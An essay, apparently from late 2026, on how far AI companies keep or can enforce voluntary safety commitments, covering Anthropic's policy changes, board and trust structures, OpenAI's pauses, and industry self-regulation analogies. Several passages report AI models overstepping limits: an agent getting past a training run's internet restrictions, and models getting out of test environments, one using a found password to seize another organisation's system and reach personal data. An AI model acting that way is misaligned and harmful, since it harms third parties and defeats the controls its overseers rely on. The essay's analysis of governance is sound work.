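The new policy does create some duties of candour. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and say whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it thinks the industry's models are very dangerous but carries on partly because its rivals would anyway, it has to say so. It must also compare its safeguards with its rivals' and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (described in a later section) must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument about rivals.

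techtrenches.dev complains that Anthropic replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that documents it. That is a fair description of the loss. Still, a company that has to write "our models are dangerous, and so are everyone else's" gives governments a good reason to step in.

Karnofsky, Williams and Freund gave good reasons for a different policy, but critics such as Mowshowitz and aysja can accept those reasons and still say that Anthropic broke a promise.

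As far as anyone outside knows, Anthropic never trained a model that the old policy forbade. It withdrew the rule first and gave its reasons. It kept its promise if it had promised only to follow the rule while it was in force, but not if it had promised to keep the rule in force. The published text allowed for revision, but a rule like this is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive, and this one had certainly become more expensive. According to techtrenches.dev, investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the pledge. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, another newsletter article, gives a valuation of $380 billion for the month the company dropped it. The critics are right that people lost something they had been given reason to count on, even though Anthropic was open about the change.

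### What Anthropic still promises about its competitors

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on how its competitors behave. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those that pass the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The version that took effect in July 2026 contains these terms:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
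| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes |
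| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose that three companies have highly capable models. Anthropic and one rival are careful, and the other rival is not. Anthropic doesn't have to delay as the leader, because its rivals also have highly capable models. It doesn't have to delay to match the careful rival either, because that promise applies only if every competitor is careful. It has to try to copy the careful rival's better safeguards if they are cheap enough, but it can keep training meanwhile. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation that worries people most.

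Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is also unlikely to matter soon, if Amodei is right that the leading companies are only a few months apart. Its promise to match careful competitors is more useful, because rivals in an assurance problem need to know that their own caution won't let Anthropic take the lead. But Anthropic doesn't name these competitors, and it decides whether the evidence about them is strong enough.

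Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable, and it has changed the definition. In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold can also be met if AI progress is running at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. In that case, it must also be plausible that automated research is largely responsible and likely that progress will accelerate further. The threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

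This definition may describe the danger better than the February version did, but it gives the company a lot to argue about. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80 per cent of the increase. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because it covers well-specified tasks rather than overall progress, but it does suggest that the definition could soon decide whether these promises apply.

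Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it might also pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and the policy now says that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic could keep that promise by thinking hard about a pause and then deciding against it. In June it also offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which techtrenches.dev called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That may be too pessimistic about the rivals, but it is right to worry that a single refusal would release Anthropic from the pledge.

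### Safeguards that depend on rivals elsewhere

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

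If every company followed this rule of weakening its safeguards only after another had done so, and then only part of the way, none could start a decline in standards. But one company without such a rule could lead all the others to weaken theirs. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so the public can at least hold it to that. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, which would be a natural time to reconsider this one.

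Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its decision to adopt the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't say which developers mattered or promise to disclose when it held back a safeguard for this reason, so it would be difficult for outsiders to tell whether Google had broken its commitments.

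These clauses are hard to reconcile with what the companies had told governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They did not make this conditional on what competitors did. A company that now says it can't hold back alone seems to be withdrawing part of that commitment. Its best defence is that the agreement let each company set its own thresholds, but on that reading a company could comply simply by raising them.

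The companies also agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft just in time and promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that xAI had missed this deadline, and the company published its framework in August. Missing the deadline was less serious than dropping a pledge to pause, but it is the clearest broken promise in the record because the date was easy to check.

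In February 2025, Meta published a framework committing it to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. It hasn't said publicly that any model reached that point. In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The delay is some evidence that a company can hold back without an agreement, but people outside Meta have little besides Zuckerberg's word to judge it by.

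### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the US military worth up to $200 million. The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems.

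Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, two days after his company dropped its pledge to pause. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said he would apply the label. Anthropic went to court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The dispute still mattered to investors that autumn. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks that Anthropic described to them.

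Anthropic's competitors didn't join the refusal. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but within hours of Trump's order OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it allowed the military to use the models for all lawful purposes. Critics replied that American law permits much surveillance, such as buying personal data from brokers. A few days later OpenAI added wording against deliberately spying on Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

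Anthropic's refusal to abandon its limits under severe pressure is the best example of an AI company keeping a promise of restraint. The limits were clear and didn't depend on what its rivals did. Outsiders could also be confident that Anthropic hadn't secretly given in, because the Pentagon would have wanted to publicise it.

After Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI felt it had to show that it had similar limits, and then strengthened them, which it might not have done if Anthropic had quietly signed. This counts against the replaceability argument, which implies that the refusal achieved nothing because the Pentagon found another supplier within a day. It is harder to say how much the limits restrain the military, because OpenAI has published only parts of its contract.

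The refusal also weakens Anthropic's claim, made in the same week, that a company can't commit to restraint on its own. The cases differ, because Anthropic could lose a military contract and remain a leading developer, but might lose that position after a long pause. Even so, the company showed that it can keep a unilateral commitment when it treats it as settled rather than as a strategy to review.

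### OpenAI's pauses

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development if a model reached the Critical level of danger, until it had specified safeguards that met a standard fit for that level. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

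NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* connects OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training with the attack on Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

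OpenAI did stop some of its work, which was probably a real sacrifice. But its framework called for a halt to further development, and OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. It could answer that it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that the safeguards were ready by the time it did. That may well be true, but OpenAI judged both the danger and the safeguards itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise or interpreted it to fit a launch date.

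A second round of restraint followed soon afterwards. On 20 September an agent got past the internet restrictions on a training run. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-use training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

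Shelving a release is easier to verify than pausing a training run because customers can see that the product hasn't arrived, though they still have to take the company's word for the reason. Shelving a release also doesn't stop the company from building the next version. Zvi Mowshowitz was already waiting to see version 6.2 when he wrote *Anthropic Files Its S-1* in late October.

OpenAI mostly acted after something had gone wrong. That is much better than carrying on, but a framework is supposed to make a company stop before its agents break into somebody else's computers.

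### Anthropic's halted tests and delayed training

Anthropic had accidents too. It disclosed in its October share prospectus that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, for between 10 and 34 hours at a time. NDTV reports that a mistake during hacking tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model, while working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. It then changed settings and reached someone's personal data.

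Anthropic says it told everyone affected. It suspended some of its hacking tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Suspending the tests was a sensible form of restraint because the tests themselves were doing the damage. But developers need tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so if the company had gone on to release new models untested, the suspension would have made people less safe.

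The company had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev. If so, it was a larger sacrifice than any Anthropic made while its pledge to pause was in force, which supports the company's claim that it doesn't need a pledge in order to hold back. But without the pledge, nobody could have accused it of breaking a promise if it had released Mythos in March.

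On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide, so it had put off pretraining the next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, and would also wait briefly before using new frontier models in research to improve their successors. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

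Critics soon asked how anyone could tell that the training delay was real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models. If so, it would have needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway, and could have described an ordinary gap in its schedule as a pause. Another reader replied that somebody inside would expose a deception on that scale. Exposure would be quite likely if the whole story were false, but less likely if the company had only exaggerated, since employees might disagree about the original schedule.

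techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside saw the original date and that nobody outside will see pretraining begin. It adds that Anthropic's products kept arriving in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. These releases don't contradict the announcement, because a delay in pretraining affects products that would appear months later. They do mean that customers had nothing to notice.

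The best independent evidence is Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, which had already told investors about the delay. techtrenches.dev quotes it as saying that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". The company warned that such pauses could hold back revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so even techtrenches.dev believes that something was moved.

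The two accounts of the delay differ slightly. According to NDTV's description of the prospectus, Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft, which is also in its commercial interest. Amodei's essay adds the quality of the model's alignment as a main reason, which could be a fuller explanation or a more flattering one. The essay also calls the decision recent, although the company had disclosed it five weeks earlier. NDTV's headline exaggerates, since Anthropic delayed a training run rather than halting one.

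Anthropic probably delayed the training, but nobody outside can say how much the delay hurt the company. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them at the time. The delay goes further than Mowshowitz expected from the prospectus. He had found little sign in it that Anthropic would slow down on its own, beyond letting in embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access to the company much like an employee's.

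Anthropic has kept its September promise to begin working with such evaluators. It could use them to settle most of the argument about the delay. An evaluator could find out when the company originally planned to start pretraining, check what its computers did during the delay, and tell the public when pretraining begins.

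## Can a company bind itself?

An evaluator could tell the public that Anthropic had restarted training early, but could not stop the company from doing so. Anthropic decided on the delay by itself and can end it by itself, which is the weakness of any promise people make only to themselves.

A woman who promises her sister that she will stop smoking needs her sister's permission to start again. If she promised only herself, she can release herself at any time. Thomas Hobbes concluded in *Leviathan* (1651) that such a promise does not bind, since anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer used this reasoning to argue against all duties to oneself. Daniel Muñoz replied, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), that a duty can be coherent even if the person who has it can release themselves from it. A lender can forgive a debt at any moment,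 but the borrower owes her the money until she does.

Muñoz's reply seems right, but it gives outsiders little to rely on. Anthropic's old pledge to pause may have been a real duty while it was in force, but the company could still end it in February.

A company can try to bind itself by giving some of its people powers that the rest can't easily take back, much as Odysseus ordered his crew not to untie him from the mast. The political theorist Jon Elster made Odysseus the standard example of self-binding, but later argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions and seem to bind themselves are often binding others.

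A company can bind itself by letting others take it to court. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A bank lends to a company because it can sue if the company doesn't repay. So it matters a great deal who can sue an AI company that abandons its public purpose.

### Who can enforce a public purpose?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

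Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the practical difference in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, they would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

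This allows directors to hold back but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the charter names a public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone injured by an AI company can still sue for her injuries, but not over the company's neglect of its purpose.

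Shareholders who sue must meet a difficult test. If the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, a court will accept any decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board that released a risky model to keep up with its rivals would probably pass, and so would one that delayed it. The company has to report to shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but the statute doesn't require an outside audit. Shareholders have rarely brought such cases. Those with enough shares to sue usually want a higher share price, and a lawsuit to make the company more cautious would probably lower it.

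The form's main moral effect is therefore that a director of Anthropic can't excuse putting profit first by saying that the law required it.

Experience with listed public benefit corporations is also limited. Those before Anthropic included the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and Boston 25 News notes that all of them are much smaller than the AI companies. In the same article, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

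### The trustees who choose Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Anthropic thought this was not enough, so it created a trust with five trustees, who have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits.

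The trustees' power comes from a special share that lets them elect some of the directors. According to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they began with one seat out of five and would gain a majority over time or as the company raised money. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, quotes Anthropic's announcement that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority on 14 April 2026. They were not yet a majority when the board dropped the pledge to pause seven weeks earlier.

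The trustees can't run the company. In TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. It can only choose directors who might do so. This makes a sudden crisis less likely, but trustees who object to a release have to find, elect and persuade new directors before anything changes.

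Before the company went public, its investors could also overrule the trustees. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions that allowed changes to the Trust without the trustees' consent. Critics had already wondered whether these provisions made the Trust useless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the Trust's whole purpose is to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and that its designers could fail to make it do this without having any bad intentions.

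Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the failsafe was a strength. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper Fried wrote with Idan Reiter about "mission guardians", people with the power to override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. Fried and Reiter found only three firms that had installed such guardians, and the earliest was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors whom it couldn't easily remove. In 2021 the directors decided to stop licensing the brand in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there.

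Fried concludes that guardians behave more sensibly if investors can dismiss them, and he expects them to drop plans that investors strongly dislike. This may be good advice for investors, but it counts against the arrangement as a way of binding the company. If guardians give way whenever investors feel strongly, they will give way over a delay that costs billions of dollars, which is when the public most needs them to stand firm.

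The 2026 versions of Anthropic's safety policy gave the trustees powers beyond approving some Risk Reports. Version 3.2, from April, required Anthropic to brief them regularly. It also let them demand an outside review of a report and approve the choice of reviewers, so a trustee who suspects that the company has understated a danger can now get a second opinion.

But the trustees still can't protect the policy itself. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The board can therefore remove a rule even if the trustees object. If the wording were "with the consent of" instead, independent people could refuse to release Anthropic from its commitments. This would constrain the company only if it wanted to weaken the policy against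 the trustees' wishes.

Other clauses make it harder for Anthropic to break the rules unnoticed. At least 200 employees see each final Risk Report unredacted, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

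### After the stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia. The shares sold at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17.

After the listing, the seven co-founders together hold one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders on those matters. The Trust keeps its own special share, and several reports say simply that it elects four of the seven directors.

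The trustees only partly control the fourth seat. Boston 25 News explains that they elect three directors outright and that the other shareholders, including the founders, elect three. The trustees nominate the seventh director, who could break a tie, but they need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control this committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. So if the trustees and the founders disagree about safety, the trustees can count on only three of the seven votes.

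With their employees' help, founders can also overrule the Trust, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote on special matters through shares that they mostly receive in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This is a clever choice of voters, because people who have given their stock away have less to gain personally from a rash release. But they may still want their charities to have more money, and they still work for the founders.

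In Elster's terms, this arrangement mainly binds people other than the founders. It protects the founders from investors who might demand faster releases, which is valuable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. But Anthropic's own leaders, not its investors, rewrote the pledge in February, and those leaders now have more votes than anyone.

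The founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Dario Amodei's shares and options were worth about $24 billion at the first day's closing price, so the fifth he can keep comes to nearly $5 billion. He may be indifferent to that money, but the public shouldn't have to depend on his indifference.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, though he thinks it still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. KSL reports that once those founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider would need more than one election to take over the board. The trustees will therefore have the most power after the departure of today's leaders, whose promises people are relying on.

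Anthropic has meanwhile bound itself to its suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the pace of its third quarter. With over $130 billion in cash before the listing, the company can afford to delay a model by six weeks. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because the company would still owe its data centre suppliers and they could sue for payment, while the people protected by the pause could not sue to enforce it.

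The listing did help outsiders in two ways. Investors can sue over false statements in the company's filings, and Gadinis expects their questions to bring out more information. It also became much cheaper to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. Shareholders of an unlisted company need 2 per cent of its stock to bring such a suit, which for Anthropic was worth about $22 billion at the offer price. Shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million of stock, or about 20,600 shares at the first closing price. A group of worried citizens could buy that many and sue. They would probably lose, but they might first make the directors explain their decision to a judge.

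### OpenAI's board and its Foundation

OpenAI tried a stronger form of binding, but its board's legal powers proved weak on their own. Until 2025 a nonprofit board controlled the business and had no duty to shareholders. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, put pressure on the board, and Altman was back within five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

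The board had the legal right to dismiss him. But if the staff had left for Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with no one to build its models. A power to stop a company works only if the company's staff will accept its use.

Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman is still there while the board members who cared about safety have gone, along with several leading safety researchers. He has a point, but it isn't clear that the directors were trying to stop something dangerous. Gioino reports that the dismissal was partly about safety, but the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. The directors also gave staff almost no explanation. A board that published good evidence of a dangerous model might win over more of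 the staff, so the episode doesn't prove that such boards always lose.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI couldn't settle the terms alone, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

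- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

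These conditions are stricter on paper than anything that binds Anthropic, whose directors may always weigh profit against safety. OpenAI also needs the agreement of public officials to change its promises, because it made them to those officials, whereas a company can change a self-imposed policy on its own. Fried wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the officials for changes that would make its shares easier to sell.

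In practice, much depends on people who have little reason to say no. Gioino reports that nearly every director of OpenAI's Foundation also sits on the company's board, and that Fried thinks Altman chose the current board. The Foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares. Anthropic's trustees lose nothing when a delay lowers the share price, but OpenAI's Foundation could lose billions of dollars that it means to spend on good causes, so its charitable motives can make a delay look selfish.

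Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued in 2024 to hold it to its original purpose, arguing that its leaders had betrayed a charitable mission for profit. In 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She thought it was a close question whether his donations had created a charitable trust, because he was relying largely on emails and public statements rather than a signed agreement. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him.

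The verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI honoured its commitments to the public. A donor can lose because he sued too late or never had an agreement, whatever the charity did with his money. Musk also owns a competing AI company, which made him an awkward representative of the public. His case suggests that donors who want to bind a company should get its promise in writing, including who may enforce it.

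### How well do AI companies keep voluntary commitments?

Most of the industry's promises have no trustees or attorneys general to enforce them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored each company's disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero.

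A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company might still have excellent security and not disclose it, which is sometimes wise. A company could also score well by publishing documents that change nothing. The scores don't show whether a company did something because it had promised to or would have done it anyway. But the public gains very little from a public promise that nobody can check, so the low scores for security matter even if the security is good.

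The AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, asks independent experts to grade companies using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, the experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can't control.

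Grades like these are hard to interpret. A C+ combines very different things, such as a company's policy on whistleblowers and its research on controlling models, and another panel might weigh them differently. The experts grade against what they think the danger requires, so someone who thinks the danger is remote will find the grades too harsh. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the letter grades. The edition also predates the intrusions and delays of 2026.

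Neither study shows what happens inside a company when a safety team objects to a launch. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) tries to get closer by comparing Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for cases where an ethics team still exists but has lost its influence on decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company talks about ethics mainly to impress outsiders. Suppression can happen without anyone being hostile to ethics. Reviewers may get three days instead of three weeks, or be allowed to advise but not to refuse. Legal, security and product teams may each think another team is responsible.

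Frimpong finds these problems in all four companies and concludes that stronger competition can weaken ethical oversight even where good procedures exist. The description is believable, and it fits OpenAI's decision to release its flattering model despite some testers' doubts. But the study relies on governance documents, public statements and reports about companies already known for such disputes. All four were competing hard, so the study has no company under less pressure to compare them with and can't show that competition caused the problem. To test that, a researcher would need records of how often safety teams objected, and how often they won, before and after a rival's launch.

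### When an industry polices itself

A company that can't bind itself might let its competitors help bind it, because they understand the technology and may suffer from one another's accidents. Two American industries tried this after disasters, with very different results.

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public trust in the whole chemical industry collapsed, and a few years later the main American trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt more than a hundred safety and environmental practices, but during the 1990s they largely assessed their own progress.

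Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Members had been dirtier than non-members before the programme started. Afterwards, they improved no faster and, on some estimates, more slowly. The association had not expelled a single member for failing to follow the practices.

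King and Lenox explained this by the lack of penalties. A dirty firm could join, enjoy the better reputation and change little. Because firms were not assigned to the programme at random, members might have differed from non-members in ways that the figures didn't capture. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using influences that made firms more likely to join but should not have directly affected their pollution. They studied 1988 to 2001 and got an even worse result, estimating that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

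A companion study, however, found that membership reduced accidents by about 69 per cent, or three a year per hundred plants. Both estimates depend on the correction being right, and it is surprising that the same programme made plants both dirtier and safer. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's factory and embarrasses every other member, while a little extra pollution saves money and attracts no notice. Self-regulation may therefore work better for harms that companies themselves fear.

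In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, who interviewed many of the people involved, called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close them all.

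| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who checked members | Mostly the members themselves | Visiting teams that included staff from other plants |
| Penalty for poor performance | No expulsions | Low grades before other chief executives, dearer insurance, pressure on the board |
| Who paid for one member's accident | Mainly that member, though others lost public trust | All reactor owners, by law |
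| Competition between members | Often direct | Little, since most had local monopolies |

INPO could put severe pressure on a company, of a kind no one in Responsible Care faced. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been pressing the owner to improve for years. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the owner's directors a damning account of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left.

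The Price-Anderson Act also gives each reactor owner a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. If the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

Safety improved a great deal. The average American reactor shut down automatically without warning about seven times in 1980 and less than twice a year by the early 1990s. INPO can't claim all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after 1979, and every operator joined INPO, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. INPO also keeps its reports from the public, and it can miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

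AI companies suffer from each other's failures only up to a point. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably lead to strict laws for all of them, but a smaller failure can benefit its rivals. When OpenAI nearly fell apart in 2023, companies that had built products on its models looked for an alternative, and TheWrap observed that Anthropic was waiting for them. Power companies with local monopolies could show each other their mistakes without losing customers, but an AI company that explains a safety technique may also help a rival build a better product.

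The leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, mainly to share research and good practice. It would need inspectors and penalties to do what INPO does. Developers could agree to contribute to a common fund for the victims of any member's accident, which would give each a reason to insist on inspecting the others. But a careless company could refuse to join, whereas reactor owners in practice had to join INPO. INPO's members also knew that the federal regulator could shut their plants if INPO failed to make them improve.

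## Which duties need rules that bind every company?

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law giving a regulator the power over AI developers that the nuclear regulator has over reactors. Whether Congress should pass one depends on the duty, because an AI company can meet some duties whatever its rivals do, but others only if they meet them too.

### Assurance and fairness

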